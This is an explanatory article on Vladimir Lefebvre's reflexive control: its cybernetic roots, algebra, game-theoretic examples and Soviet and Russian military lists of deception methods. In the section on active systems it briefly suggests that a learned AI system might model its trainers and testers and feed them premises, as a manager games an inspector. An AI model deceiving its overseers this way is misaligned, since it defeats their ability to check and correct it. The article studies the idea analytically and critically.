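# Reflexive control: steering an opponent's decisions by shaping its premises

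## How one side can steer another through its beliefs

Reflexive control means steering another person's decisions by shaping the premises behind them. One side, the initiator, gives the other side, the target, something to base a decision on, such as a report, a rumour, or a row of tanks parked where a reconnaissance aircraft will photograph them. The target reasons from it in its usual way and, on its own, makes the choice the initiator wanted. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, developed the idea in the 1960s while doing military research, and Soviet and later Russian officers adopted it. The idea grew out of cybernetics, the study of control in machines, living things and organisations.

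### The feedback loop

Someone sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat compares that setting with the reading of a small thermometer inside its case, and switches the boiler on when the reading is too low and off when it is too high. The thermostat is the controller, the on and off signals are its commands, and the heated room is the controlled process. The thermometer reading is the feedback, the information about the controlled process that reaches the controller. Draughts and sunshine disturb the room's temperature all day, and the thermostat can correct for them only because the reading changes when the temperature does.

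A thermostat also has a very crude internal model of the room. Its designer wired it on the assumptions that the reading at the case is the temperature of the whole room and that running the boiler will warm the room. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, a survey from the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, count such a model among the prerequisites of good control. Without one, a controller cannot predict how the process will respond to a command, so it has no basis for choosing the best command.

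Now suppose somebody puts a lamp next to the thermostat. The lamp warms the air around the case to 23 degrees, so the boiler stays off while the rest of the room cools to 16. The thermostat is working as its designer intended, and the person with the lamp has touched neither the boiler nor the dial.

An army commander works in the same kind of loop, but a more complex one. The commander sends orders to the troops and uses scouts' reports, photographs and intercepted messages to work out where everyone is and what the enemy intends. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a study written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reproduces a diagram of the loop in which the controlling side senses, processes, compares, decides and acts. Whatever enters at the first step affects all the later ones. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory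 and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) quotes a 1995 passage in which the Russian colonel S. Leonenko makes a similar point about commanders. He writes that the enemy decides based on the idea he has formed of the situation, including the opposing troops, their installations and whatever he knows of their commander's intentions.

Whoever supplies a controller's information has some influence over its commands, but how much depends on the controller. A commander usually has several sources and can check one against another. He may distrust a report because it is too convenient, or his orders may leave him no choice regardless of the reports. A lamp whose heat fools one thermostat will fool every other of the same make, but two generals may respond differently to the same false report, so the initiator needs a model of the particular person it is trying to influence.

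### Lefebvre's definition

The name comes from this modelling of other minds. "Reflexion", spelled with an x in this field, comes from a Latin word for bending back and does not mean a knee-jerk reflex. Novikov and Chkhartishvili distinguish a person's reflexion on their own beliefs from reflexion on what other people believe and how those people decide. Reflexive control depends on the second kind, since the initiator reconstructs the target's reasoning and then supplies premises for it.

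Lefebvre defined the term in *Algebra of Conflict*, a 1968 booklet he wrote with the philosopher Georgy Smolyan. In the translation Chotikul quotes, reflexive control is the process of "transferring grounds for making decisions from one opponent to the other". Lefebvre gave a longer version in a report published in the United States in 1984, in which one side conveys specially prepared information to a partner or an opponent "to incline him to voluntarily make the predetermined decision". Thomas uses nearly the same sentence and adds that the decision is the one the initiator desires.

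The 1968 wording describes what passes between the two sides, while the 1984 wording adds a purpose, since the initiator has already chosen the decision it wants the target to make. The 1984 wording also allows the target to be a partner rather than an enemy. Neither wording requires the information to be false. A true document, shown to the right person on the right day, would qualify. The target must reach the conclusion through its own judgement, without being forced.

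A "ground", or premise, is anything the target bases its decision on. One premise is its picture of the situation, such as how many guns stand on a hill. Another is its goal, and an initiator might persuade an attacker that a certain bridge is worth more than the town behind it. The target's decision rule is also a premise. A commander whose manual forbids frontal attacks on prepared positions will avoid attacking head-on anything that looks like a prepared position. Finally, the target has beliefs about what the initiator believes, and the initiator can influence those too, for instance by arranging for the target to discover that the initiator expects an attack in the north. Lefebvre devised an algebra to keep track of these layers of belief.

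To the initiator, the target is itself a controlled process, so the question of feedback arises again. Chotikul reports that Soviet researchers found an initiator could plant a premise, receive no information about how the target had taken it, and still get the decision it wanted. This is believable where the initiator knows the target's habits of reasoning well, because a good enough model of the target can replace feedback. Novikov and Chkhartishvili also describe feedback as a key but not compulsory part of control. But Chotikul gives no details of the experiments, and an initiator without feedback cannot learn that the target has seen through the trick.

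### A weak flank that looks strong

A small example shows the mechanism and introduces a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Each party is a player, and a player's payoff is what it gets from a given outcome.

A defender holds a line with a weak northern flank and a stronger southern one, and has a single reserve to place behind one of them. An attacker must choose where to strike. Suppose that the attacker would gain the following ground, in kilometres:

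| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 4 | 8 |
| Attack in the south | 3 | 1 |

The attacker's payoff is the ground it gains, and the defender loses the same amount. A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what it expects the others to do. The attacker gains more by attacking in the north wherever the reserve is, taking 4 kilometres instead of 3 if the reserve is in the north and 8 instead of 1 if it is in the south. The defender's best response to a northern attack is to put the reserve in the north and lose 4 kilometres instead of 8. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

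To predict that the two sides will end up there, a theorist normally assumes that the table is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Novikov and Chkhartishvili point out that much of game theory rests on this assumption because it guarantees that all the players have the same game in mind.

The defender, acting as initiator, now breaks the assumption. It fills the northern flank with dummy guns and lets the attacker's aircraft photograph them. (The Russian general M. D. Ionov's list of methods, which Thomas reproduces, includes mock installations that show force in a weak place.) The attacker concludes that a northern attack would gain nothing, wherever the reserve is. The top row of its table now contains two zeros, so the south is the better choice in every case. The attacker also expects a sensible defender to see this and keep the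 reserve in the south, so it expects to gain 1 kilometre. The defender does keep the reserve there, and the attack gains 1 kilometre, where an undeceived attacker would have gained 4.

The attacker reasoned correctly and chose a best response in the game it believed it was playing, but its belief about the game was false. The outcome won't correct that belief, because the attacker expected 1 kilometre and got 1 kilometre. A target can stay deceived for a long time if everything it observes agrees with the false premise.

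If the attacker recognises the dummies as fake, it strikes north while the reserve is in the south, and the table shows the defender losing 8 kilometres, twice what it would have lost with no deception. To benefit fully from a planted premise, the initiator has to act as though the target believes it. The defender could have put up the dummies and kept the reserve in the north as a precaution, but a deceived attacker would then have gained 3 kilometres in the south, removing most of the benefit.

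### Where the idea came from

Soviet authorities at first rejected cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience, contrary to Marxist doctrine. According to Chotikul, they had changed their minds by 1956 because they needed better technology and fewer damaging mistakes in decision-making. In the early 1960s, one of the main tasks of the Defence Ministry's First Computer Centre was to find ways of optimising decisions. Lefebvre, born in Leningrad in 1936, worked on algorithms at the centre in a unit under a Colonel Tkachenko.

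In 1963, while his colleagues were using game theory, Lefebvre proposed a modelling system in which one unit simulated one's own decisions, a second simulated the adversary's, and a third made the choice. Critics objected that a commander should follow the principle of guaranteed results and decide independently of what the adversary might decide. In the example above, a defender following that principle would put the reserve in the north, because the defender could then lose no more than 4 kilometres. Lefebvre replied with the idea of reflexive control. He argued that the adversary also decides from information, and that one can alter this information so that the adversary chooses what looks optimal to him but in fact suits the other side. The critics still had a point, because their rule, unlike Lefebvre's, protects the defender against losing 8 kilometres.

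In *В.А. Лефевру — 80*, a tribute for Lefebvre's eightieth birthday, Smolyan (Смолян, 2016) also dates the idea to Lefebvre's work on modelling strategic conflicts in the mid-1960s. Smolyan credits him with describing the two sides far more fully than traditional game theory could. Lefebvre also coined the term "reflexive games" in 1965 and published his first book, *Conflicting Structures*, in 1967.

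Much of the early history comes from Lefebvre himself, and some of it is hard to check. He told Chotikul that the subject became secret soon after a KGB officer wrote a classified report on his work in 1968. But two senior officers, V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, discussed reflexive control in a 1976 book from the Soviet military publishing house. Perhaps the authorities classified only particular applications and not the general idea. Chotikul also wrote to alarm American readers, and her conclusion moves from reflexive control to the danger of Soviet psychic research, so her estimate of how much the theory mattered in Moscow is probably somewhat too high.

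In 1974 Lefebvre and his wife Victorina left for the United States. By the early 1980s he was a professor at the University of California, Irvine, and had turned from studying how to deceive opponents to studying moral judgement. His *Algebra of Conscience* (1982) contrasts an ethical system in which a good end does not justify a bad means, which he thought dominant in the West, with one in which it does, which he thought dominant in the Soviet Union. Umpleby, an admirer who recalls meeting him in those years, writes in *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition* that the US and Soviet governments both used this theory at the highest levels as the Soviet Union broke up, but he cites no document for it.

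Lefebvre kept working on the older subject. Besides the 1984 report on reflexive control, he wrote *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory* (1998) for the US Army Research Laboratory. It aims to predict the choices people actually make, whereas classical game theory looks for the best ones. In an interview with Petrovsky in *Космизм рефлексии Лефевра* (Петровский, 2013), he complained that a physicist asked about acceleration can point to a model of motion, while a psychologist asked about guilt can only paraphrase the word. Lefebvre, who died in 2020, had spent his career trying to build the model that psychology lacked.

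### When the controlled process reasons about its controller

Engineers mostly build their models of control for things like boilers. A boiler may break, and a room may lose heat faster than expected, but neither is aware of the thermostat. The feedback problems that worry engineers in such systems are noise, delay and broken sensors. STAMP, safety researcher Nancy Leveson's accident model, explains accidents by inadequate control, and there too a controller's false picture of the process can lead to disaster without anyone intending it.

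Novikov and Chkhartishvili distinguish passive systems, such as technical ones, from active ones, which include people. They note that an active system may predict and assess what its controller does. For example, a factory manager who knows that the inspector comes on Tuesdays can arrange for Tuesdays to go well. The inspector then uses a sound checklist and draws sound conclusions from premises that the manager supplied.

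In the military example, both sides were commanders, and each controlled its own troops. In the factory, the inspector is supposed to control a process that includes the manager, but the manager is the initiator and the inspector is the target. Better instruments may not help much, because a manager who knows what they measure can prepare for them too. Lefebvre's idea interests people who study safety because it describes feedback that goes wrong when something inside the controlled process has a model of the controller and uses it. A learned AI system might come to do the same with the people who train and test it.

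## Lefebvre's formal theory and the ranks of reflexion

Lefebvre's early algebra is a shorthand for who has a picture of what. The letter T stands for the situation, such as a defensive line with its guns and one reserve. A small letter after the T names somebody who has a picture of it, so Tx is the situation as X sees it. When two letters follow the T, the last one names the person whose picture it is, so Txy is Y's picture of X's picture, and Tyx is X's picture of Y's.

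In the weak-flank example, let X be the defender and Y the attacker. T contains a weak northern flank, and so does Tx, because the defender knows its own line. Once the attacker's aircraft have photographed the dummy guns, Ty contains a strong northern flank. Txy does too, since the attacker assumes that the defender knows how many guns it owns. Tyx is the defender's idea of what the attacker believes, and it matches Ty if the deception is working. The letters only label the pictures, so checking whether a picture is true requires comparing its contents with T.

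A plus sign joins pictures that exist at the same time. T + Tx + Ty describes a situation, T, and two people, X and Y, who each see it without considering what the other sees. The general formula for two sides in a conflict, which Chotikul reproduces, is the sum of T, a block ending in x for everything in X's mind, and a block ending in y for everything in Y's. Each block can itself be a polynomial containing a situation, an X and a Y.

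### Adding a layer of awareness

When somebody becomes aware of how things stand, Lefebvre multiplies the polynomial by an operator. For X the operator is (1 + x). The 1 keeps everything that was already there, and the x adds X's picture of it:

T(1 + x) = T + Tx

Suppose that Y now notices both the situation and the fact that X has seen it:

(T + Tx)(1 + y) = T + Tx + Ty + Txy

Y has a picture of X's picture, but the sum contains no Tyx, so X does not know that Y has been watching. If Y had looked first and X second, the result would be T + Ty + Tx + Tyx, and X would have a picture of Y's picture. Unlike in school algebra, xy and yx are different here, because the order shows who is looking at whom.

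If X looks twice, the multiplication gives T + Tx + Tx + Txx. The two copies of Tx count as one, because X either has a given picture or does not. Txx is X's picture of its own picture, which Novikov and Chkhartishvili would class as self-reflexion.

Common knowledge requires every possible string of x's and y's, however long, so no finite number of multiplications produces it. A theorist can write it only as an equation in which the whole polynomial contains itself, Q = T + Qx + Qy.

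### Reflexive control as a transfer

Chotikul also reproduces a list of ten ways to conduct reflexive control, most of them written as transformations of one term into another. The first is the transfer of false information about the situation, Tyx → Ty. The initiator, X, forms an idea of what it wants the target, Y, to see, and then makes Y see it. For example, the defender wants the attacker to see a strong northern flank, so it builds dummy guns to create that impression.

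The next three entries have the same form, with another letter in place of T. The initiator can transfer a goal, a doctrine (the target's rule for solving problems) or a ready-made decision. Representing the target's beliefs about the initiator's beliefs requires longer terms. Suppose the defender wants the attacker to think that the defender expects an attack in the north. The defender has to change Txy, the attacker's picture of the defender's picture, and to plan the change it needs Txyx, its own picture of Txy. The last entry on the list, neutralising the opponent's deductions, differs from the others because an initiator can spoil an opponent's reasoning without steering it towards any particular decision.

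A passage Chotikul quotes describes the transfer of grounds as X inserting itself into the process by which Y reflects the situation. The lamp came between the thermostat and the room in a similar way.

### Counting ranks

The rank of reflexion is the number of layers of "I think that you think" in a decision-maker's reasoning. One simple way to find it from the polynomial is to take the longest term that ends in the player's own letter and count how often the letter changes. A defender who has only Tx has rank 0, since he considers the ground and the guns but not what the attacker thinks. With Tyx he has rank 1, and with Txyx he has rank 2. Txx does not raise the rank, because it represents thinking about one's own thoughts, not the opponent's.

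The defender who builds dummy guns has at least rank 1, and so does the deceived attacker, who worked out where a sensible defender would keep its reserve. An attacker who recognises the dummies and asks what they are for reaches Tyxy ("the defender thinks that I think the flank is strong"), which is rank 2, and gains 8 kilometres.

According to Chotikul, Soviet theorists held that the side with the higher rank has the advantage in a conflict. That is true in this example, but it might not be if the guns were real. A rank 0 attacker would believe the photographs and stay away, while a rank 2 attacker might conclude that nobody would leave real guns in plain view, and advance on them. Extra layers of reasoning help only if the opponent actually reasons the way those layers describe. Level-k models, the nearest Western equivalent, therefore have each player think just one step further than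 it expects the others to.

There is also some doubt about what a rank should count. Novikov and Chkhartishvili separate informational reflexion, thinking about what the others know, from strategic reflexion, thinking about how they decide. A term like Tyx covers only the first. An attacker could know exactly what the defender sees and still mispredict the defender's decision, not knowing that this defender always follows the rule of guaranteed results. Novikov and Chkhartishvili assign ranks by counting strategic layers. An agent of rank 1 forecasts how the others will behave, and an agent of rank 2 allows for the possibility that some of the others are also making such forecasts.

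When Chotikul asked Lefebvre about the ranks of the two superpowers, he put American society at 0 and Soviet society at 1, and added that the Soviet figure was rising fast because of deliberate education. He seems to have offered this as an opinion, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it. A rank belongs to a particular person making a particular decision, and any American who bluffs at poker, for example, is using at least rank 1.

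### What the early algebra leaves out

The polynomials contain no payoffs. The defender's polynomial is the same whether it would lose 8 kilometres or 80 if the deception failed, so the algebra can't help the defender decide whether to put the reserve in the south and rely on the dummies. There is also no rule for deriving the actions from the pictures. Novikov and Chkhartishvili describe Lefebvre's publications on reflexive games as qualitative discussions that offer no general concept of a solution, meaning no general way to work out what the players will do. Their own school later supplied one, informational equilibrium, which is included in Novikov's survey in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026). Novikov and Chkhartishvili had a rival theory to promote, but their criticism seems fair on this point. The early algebra is useful for describing a deception and for noticing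 that somebody has forgotten a layer, but it predicts very little.

### From deception to conscience

Lefebvre's later mathematics makes predictions, and it grew out of his work on moral judgement. The model in *Algebra of Conscience*, as Umpleby describes it, has three levels: the person, the person's pictures of himself and his partner, and his doubts about those pictures. The upper levels are exponents, and whether they are added or multiplied determines which of Lefebvre's two ethical systems results. Lefebvre looked for support in surveys of Americans and Soviet émigrés, although émigrés may be a poor guide to the morals of those who stayed. Umpleby has an informal test, in which he tells conference audiences about two castles attacked by a dragon. One castle sends out a hero with open arms, the other sends a hero with sword and shield, and the dragon burns both. He then asks which castle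 they would rather live in. He reports that more people choose the second the nearer he is to Moscow, except that almost everyone at the Pentagon chooses it too. He gives no counts, and the Pentagon result suggests that the answers reflect people's occupations as well as their nationality. *Algebra of Conscience* had a foreword by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. In the Soviet Union, Schreider's *Human reflection and two systems of ethical consciousness* used a commentary on Lefebvre's two systems to set out Schreider's own approach to ethics. Umpleby also recalls a meeting in Moscow in 2000 at which one academician after another said that Lefebvre's theory had changed his life, which is evidence of how strongly people felt about the theory but not of whether it is true.

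The work on conscience also changed what Lefebvre meant by reflexion. He had in mind a human mechanism for modelling oneself and others that works automatically, without inner speech, and gives rise to feelings such as guilt. *Fast Reflexion*, a paper he wrote with the psychologist Jack Adams-Webber, repeats his 1985 statement that this mechanism is not a chain of the "I think that he thinks" kind. He regarded such chains as purely linguistic.

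Lefebvre's best-known evidence for his theory comes from psychologists' experiments in which people judged others on scales running from bad to good. *Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games* (Tarasenko, 2011) recounts that people chose the good end about 62 per cent of the time in a variety of these experiments. Lefebvre took the true value to be 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, and called it a characteristic of an "inner computer". The experiments suggest that people lean towards the good end, but they are weak support for the golden ratio, because a frequency given to two decimal places is hardly precise enough to distinguish 0.618 from 0.62 or 0.625.

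### Reflexive Game Theory

Lefebvre then used the same kind of mathematics to predict what each member of a group will choose, and called the result Reflexive Game Theory. Lefebvre (2010) bases it on an "anti-selfishness principle", under which a group member pursuing his own interests may not harm those of the group as a whole. He intended this principle to be as basic to his theory as the principle of guaranteed results, which his critics had used against him in 1963, is to classical game theory.

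Tarasenko (2010), in *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory*, sets out the calculation, which starts from a list of possible actions. Suppose a government, a, can mobilise its army (α) or open talks (β). It then has four alternatives: mobilise, {α}; talk, {β}; do both, written 1; or do nothing, written 0. The other members of the group influence the government by urging one of these alternatives on it.

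Any two members are either allies or in conflict. The theory represents alliance by conjunction, written as multiplication, which keeps only the actions both sides share. It represents conflict by disjunction, written as addition, which keeps every action that appears on either side. Tarasenko explains that allies can find a compromise but opponents never will, so the influence of both opponents remains. If one ally urges mobilisation and talks and another urges only talks, their joint influence is talks. If one urges only mobilisation and the other only talks, they share no action, and their joint influence is 0.

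Now let a and b be allies, and let c be in conflict with both. The polynomial for this group is ab + c.

The next step is meant to capture the reflexion. The theorist splits the polynomial into its parts, then splits the parts, and writes each set of parts as an exponent on the expression it came from. Lefebvre called the result the diagonal form, because it climbs up the page to the right. For this group it is

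[ab + c] ^ ( [ab] ^ ([a][b]) + [c] )

Tarasenko takes the bottom line to be the world as the subject perceives it, the exponent to be the subject's image of itself, and anything higher to be images within that image. These levels differ from ranks of reflexion because they depend on how the group divides into allies and opponents, and would be the same whether the subject was astute or foolish.

A rule that Lefebvre introduced in *Algebra of Conscience*, P^W = P + not-W, simplifies the diagonal form. Here not-W contains every action missing from W. Tarasenko (2015), in *Socializing Autonomous Units with the Reflexive Game Theory and Resonate-and-Fire neurons*, notes that the rule is the same as the logical statement "if W, then P". Starting from the top, [ab] ^ ([a][b]) is ab + not-(ab), which equals 1 because every action is either in ab or missing from it. Adding c still gives 1. The whole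 form is then ab + c + not-1. Since not-1 is empty, this equals ab + c, the original polynomial.

The exponents affect the result in other groups. If a is allied with both b and c, who are in conflict, the polynomial is a(b + c) and the form simplifies to a(b + c) + not-a.

### Solving the decision equation

Each member's choice has to satisfy a decision equation, with the member's own letter on the left and the simplified form on the right. For a in the first group, it is

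a = ab + c

The unknown a appears on both sides of the equation, so a solution is a choice that the right-hand side maps to itself, called a fixed point. *Reflexivity and Eigenform* (Kauffman, 2017) examines Lefebvre's Boolean models in terms of fixed points.

The right-hand side of the equation always includes c, so a's choice must include everything c urges. Any further action has to come from the term ab, so a can add it only if b urges it. The choice therefore lies between c and b + c. Tarasenko reaches the same limits by rewriting the equation as a = (b + c)a + c(not-a).

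Suppose that c is a hostile neighbour whose troop movements push the government towards mobilising, so that c = {α}. The result depends on the ally as follows:

| What b urges | What a can choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Mobilise |
| Mobilise | Mobilise |
| Talk | Mobilise, or mobilise and talk |
| Mobilise and talk | Mobilise, or mobilise and talk |

In the first two rows, b urges nothing beyond what c urges, and the government can choose only c. In the last two, the government is free to talk or not, and the theory has no rule for predicting which it will do.

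Oddly, the opponent's influence binds the government while the ally's is optional. This fits some cases, since a country may have to respond to troops on its border and can ignore a friend's advice. But the result follows from the decision to write conflict as addition, and one wouldn't expect it to hold for every conflict.

Tarasenko gets a stranger result for the group with the polynomial a(b + c) when b and c both urge {β} on a. The equation becomes a = {β}a + not-a, and none of the four alternatives satisfies it. Setting a to {β}, for instance, makes the right-hand side 1, and setting a to 1 makes it {β}. In the theory, this means that a cannot decide, a condition called frustration. The result is strange because a's two friends, who disagree about everything else, have given a the same advice, which one would expect to make the decision easy.

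### The inverse task

So far the influences were given and the choice was unknown. In the inverse task, somebody fixes the choice a is to make and looks for influences that will produce it. The later theory expresses reflexive control as this inverse task, and Tarasenko calls the solutions reflexive control strategies. He suggests, for example, using them in robots that talk people out of dangerous actions, since he expects people to accept a decision more readily when it feels like their own.

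Suppose that the wanted choice is {α}, mobilisation and nothing else. The government's choice lies between c and b + c, so both limits have to equal {α}:

c = {α} and b + c = {α}

The first equation fixes what c must urge. The second holds if b urges {α} or nothing, and fails if b urges talks. The solutions, with b's influence first, are therefore ({α}, {α}) and (0, {α}). Tarasenko's papers of 2010 and 2015 both reverse the second pair, printing it as ({α}, 0). With that pair the government could mobilise, but it could also do nothing. The error illustrates Tarasenko's own warning, in a footnote, that showing that {α} satisfies the decision equation proves only that the target can make the wanted choice. The target may still be free to make another. To force the choice, an initiator has to make the two limits equal.

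The solution also shows that c can make the government do both actions by urging both, whatever b says. But c can't stop the government from opening talks if b is urging them, so an opponent who wants mobilisation without talks has to stop b from urging talks.

Tarasenko's 2011 paper has a larger example, in which a director, d, is in conflict with three allied advisers, a, b and c, so the polynomial is abc + d. They urge emotional states on each other, made up of pleasure, arousal and dominance, each either present or absent. Adviser a urges pleasure and dominance, b only pleasure, and c only arousal. The influences of b and c have nothing in common, so a takes whatever state the director urges. So does b, because the influences of a and c have nothing in common either. Adviser c can still choose whether to add pleasure to the state the director urges, since a and b both urge pleasure. The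 director can remove that choice by urging a state that already includes pleasure, and so determine the states of all three advisers.

This is a neat account of divide and rule, but it leaves out most of what the early algebra was about. The equations have no T, so they cannot represent the dummy guns. An initiator can only push the target towards an action, or perhaps change the target's view of who its allies are. The second method has peculiar results. If the government came to see c as an ally too, the polynomial would be abc, the form would simplify to abc + not-(abc), which is 1, and the government would both mobilise and open talks, whatever anybody urged. Tarasenko writes that the theory has proved able to predict human choices, but his own examples are invented and show only what the equations imply.

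Other researchers tried to make the Boolean approach more useful. Taran and Shemaev (2004), in *Boolean reflexive control models and their application to describe the information struggle*, worked out formal conditions for applying reflexive control and modelled conflicts between two agents. Shemayev (2007), the same Shemaev under a different spelling, complains in *Cognitive Approach to Modeling Reflexive Control in Socio-Economic Systems* that Lefebvre's models are descriptive, rarely yield practical results easily, and ignore how a situation develops over time. He instead represents each side's beliefs about cause and effect as a map, with a number for the strength of every link. The initiator then looks for a change to the target's map that will lead the target to act in the initiator's favour, so the calculation again includes the target's picture of the situation.

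## Reflexive control in Soviet and Russian military writing

The officers who took up Lefebvre's work kept the idea of transferring premises to an opponent but mostly dropped the algebra. The polynomials are little help to an officer planning a deception, who has to decide what to find out about the enemy commander and what to show him. They wrote instead about how a commander sorts his information, and they drew up long lists of methods.

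### From the General Staff to the journals

In 1974 K. V. Tarakanov, who wrote *Mathematics and Armed Conflict*, described reflexive control as giving the enemy reasons from which he can logically infer a decision the other side has fixed in advance. Thomas (2019) quotes this description in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, a survey for the American research organisation MITRE, to show how little the definition changed in later decades.

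Druzhinin, a colonel-general on the General Staff, and Kontorov followed in 1976 with *Problems of Military Systems Engineering*. In a passage that Chotikul quotes, they write that controlling the enemy requires deep knowledge of his politics, doctrine and forces, and of his commanders' personal qualities, relations with one another and emotional state. They name four main types of reflexive control: the familiar camouflage and disinformation, plus demonstration and stimulation. Demonstration signals readiness to begin an action, as when a defender moves artillery forward in daylight. Stimulation conveys information that makes the adversary act in a predetermined way. This is nearly Lefebvre's definition of reflexive control as a whole, so the four types overlap.

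Major General M. D. Ionov also began writing on the subject in the 1970s. Thomas explains that no Soviet military encyclopedia listed "reflexive control", so the concept did not officially exist, and Ionov wrote of "control of the enemy" instead. He still used that phrase as a title in 1995. Chotikul, however, reports that Soviet officers treated reflexive control as a well-known topic and that their handbooks often referred to it. Both accounts could be true if officers discussed the idea under other names, but then the number of references depends on which terms are counted.

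In a third account, the Leiden doctoral thesis *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, Yüksel (2023) argues that Russian military thinkers became interested in the concept even later, only in the early 1990s. For the years 1990 to 2010, the thesis relies mainly on 43 articles from the journal *Military Thought*. These are good evidence of what officers argued about after the Cold War, but not of what earlier officers ignored. The book by Druzhinin and Kontorov also contradicts the late date.

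Thomas divides the history of reflexive control into four periods: a research period starting in the early 1960s, a practical period starting in the late 1970s, a short psychological and pedagogical period starting in the early 1990s, and a psycho-social period starting in the late 1990s.

The labels fit the military authors badly. Druzhinin and Kontorov were already writing for practising officers during the "research" period, and the best-known articles on combat appeared in 1995, when the field was supposedly focused on psychology and teaching. The scheme probably fits the work of civilian psychologists and systems theorists better.

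### The filter and its weak link

Colonel S. Leonenko described how reflexive control works in an army journal in 1995. Intelligence reports shape a commander's idea of the situation after passing through what Leonenko calls the filter. The filter consists of the concepts, knowledge and experience the commander uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The chief task of reflexive control is to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it.

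The initiator therefore starts by studying the target. Leonenko's filter includes the enemy's favourite combat techniques, his ways of organising a battle and a psychological portrait of him, and the initiator can fill it in using biographical data, habits and personal weaknesses. Suppose the defender of the weak northern flank learns that the attacking general distrusts deserters, trusts photographs, and believes almost anything that two separate sources confirm. The last habit is a weak link because the defender can supply both sources. He can put up dummy guns for the aircraft to photograph and have a radio operator send the routine messages of an artillery battery that does not exist.

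A false belief that gets past the opponent's filter must also lead him to the decision the defender wants. A general who avoids strong positions will turn south when he sees the guns in the north. Another might reason that nobody guards worthless ground so heavily, and attack in the north with his whole force. Both believe the photographs but apply different decision rules, so the defender needs to know the opponent's rule as well as his filter.

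Soviet writing on maskirovka, the Russian military term for concealment, camouflage and deception, contains similar advice. Chotikul reports that a deception had to look highly plausible to the enemy and fit what he already assumed about Soviet doctrine and strategy. Deceptions also had to vary. The target's experience is part of his filter, so each trick he discovers changes the filter and makes that trick harder to repeat. A Russian officer told Thomas in 1998 that surprise depends on stealth, disinformation and avoiding stereotyped behaviour.

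Ionov added that the initiator's measures should be coordinated in aim, place and time, and that they are more likely to succeed if the initiator already knows the enemy's original plan. He warned that the enemy might discover the attempt and begin countermeasures, and that better reconnaissance technology made discovery more likely. He also thought a coalition was a far more complex target than a single state, because its stability depends on conditions in each member country as well as on relations between them.

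V. N. Karankevich, writing in *Military Thought* in 2006, stressed that the real target is the person who decides what the enemy's troops will do, and that deceiving enemy reconnaissance matters less. He allowed that the information fed to the target might be partly true. A true report can be very useful to an initiator because the target can check it and will then trust its source more.

### The lists of methods

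Ionov sorted his methods into four groups, as a checklist for commanders at every level.

The first group, power pressure, includes threats, shows of force, ultimatums and limited strikes. It also includes handing authority to an irresponsible person, so that the enemy has to reckon with irrational behaviour. The second group involves presenting false information about the situation, for instance by deliberately losing important documents. The third group affects how the enemy makes decisions. A state might publish a distorted version of its own doctrine, or hold exercises that follow an apparently routine plan until the enemy comes to expect it. The fourth group changes how much time the enemy has to decide. One side can begin fighting unexpectedly, or pass on information about a similar past conflict so that the enemy thinks he recognises the pattern and decides too quickly.

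The first three groups all supply premises about the losses an action would bring, the state of the battlefield, or the procedure the other side will follow. Time pressure may leave a commander's information unchanged, but it gives him less chance to notice that the information is false.

Colonel S. A. Komov, perhaps the most prolific Russian military writer on information warfare in the 1990s, renamed reflexive control an "intellectual" method of information warfare and listed its elements in 1997. Thomas's version of the list has twelve entries, but only eleven are distinct because "overload" appears twice with slightly different wording.

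Four of the methods rely on a threat. Distraction creates a real or imaginary danger to the enemy's flank or rear as he prepares for battle, and deception makes him move forces to a threatened region. Paralysis convinces him of a specific threat to a vital interest, while deterrence convinces him that he faces insurmountable superiority. Exhaustion leads him to waste his strength on useless operations, and provocation leads him into an action that suits the initiator. Pacification lowers his guard by presenting preparations for an attack as routine training. Division persuades a member of a coalition to act against the coalition's interests. Suggestion offers information that affects the enemy legally, morally or ideologically, and pressure discredits a government before its own people. Overload sends the enemy too many messages, often conflicting ones.

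Overloading a commander does not steer him towards a chosen decision, since he may do anything or nothing. Chotikul reports that Soviet theorists called this destructive reflexive control, because it cripples the enemy's decision-making, and distinguished it from constructive reflexive control, which leads him to a decision the initiator wants.

The list has continued to grow outside Russia. De Kievit, writing in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, gives twelve mechanisms. He added the twelfth, disruption, to cover attacks on computers and sensors.

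Captain First Rank F. Chausov, who wrote for the navy's journal, defined reflexive control in 1999 as the initiator intentionally conveying information that causes the other side to make a decision "appropriate to that information". His principles are mostly about planning. The initiator should have a complete picture of the measures needed, judge realistically how able the commanders and staffs are, match methods to goals, place and time, forecast the state each side will be in when the measures take effect, and anticipate events. Chausov also proposed a numerical measure of the risk. In a 2017 article, his techniques include computer viruses and the jamming of enemy networks as well as false information, so the concept had broadened by then.

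The most systematic list of kinds of reflexive control comes from an American, Clifford Reid, who used only Soviet sources. His chapter in *Soviet Strategic Deception* (1987) distinguishes ten kinds, which Thomas reproduces. The first few resemble the transformations in Lefebvre's algebra. The right-hand column applies each kind to the weak-flank example.

| Kind of control | What the defender might do |
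|---|---|
| Transfer a picture of the situation | Put up dummy guns in the north |
| Create a goal for the opponent | Threaten a supply road that the attacker has to protect |
| Form a goal by transferring a picture | Make the south look weak, so that the attacker wants to take it |
| Transfer a picture of one's own perception | Let the attacker find a report saying that the defender expects an attack in the north |
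| Transfer a picture of one's own goal | Pretend to be preparing a retreat |
| Transfer a picture of one's own doctrine | Leak a false manual on where reserves must stand |
| Transfer one's own picture so that the opponent deduces a goal from it | Leak a false map that marks a southern bridge as the key to the whole line |
| Control of a two-sided conflict by a third party | Nothing: a neutral state feeds both sides reports that lead them to a truce |
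| Control of an opponent who is himself using reflexive control | Recognise the attacker's feint and appear to fall for it |
| Control of an opponent whose doctrine is game theory | Falsify the payoffs from which the attacker calculates |

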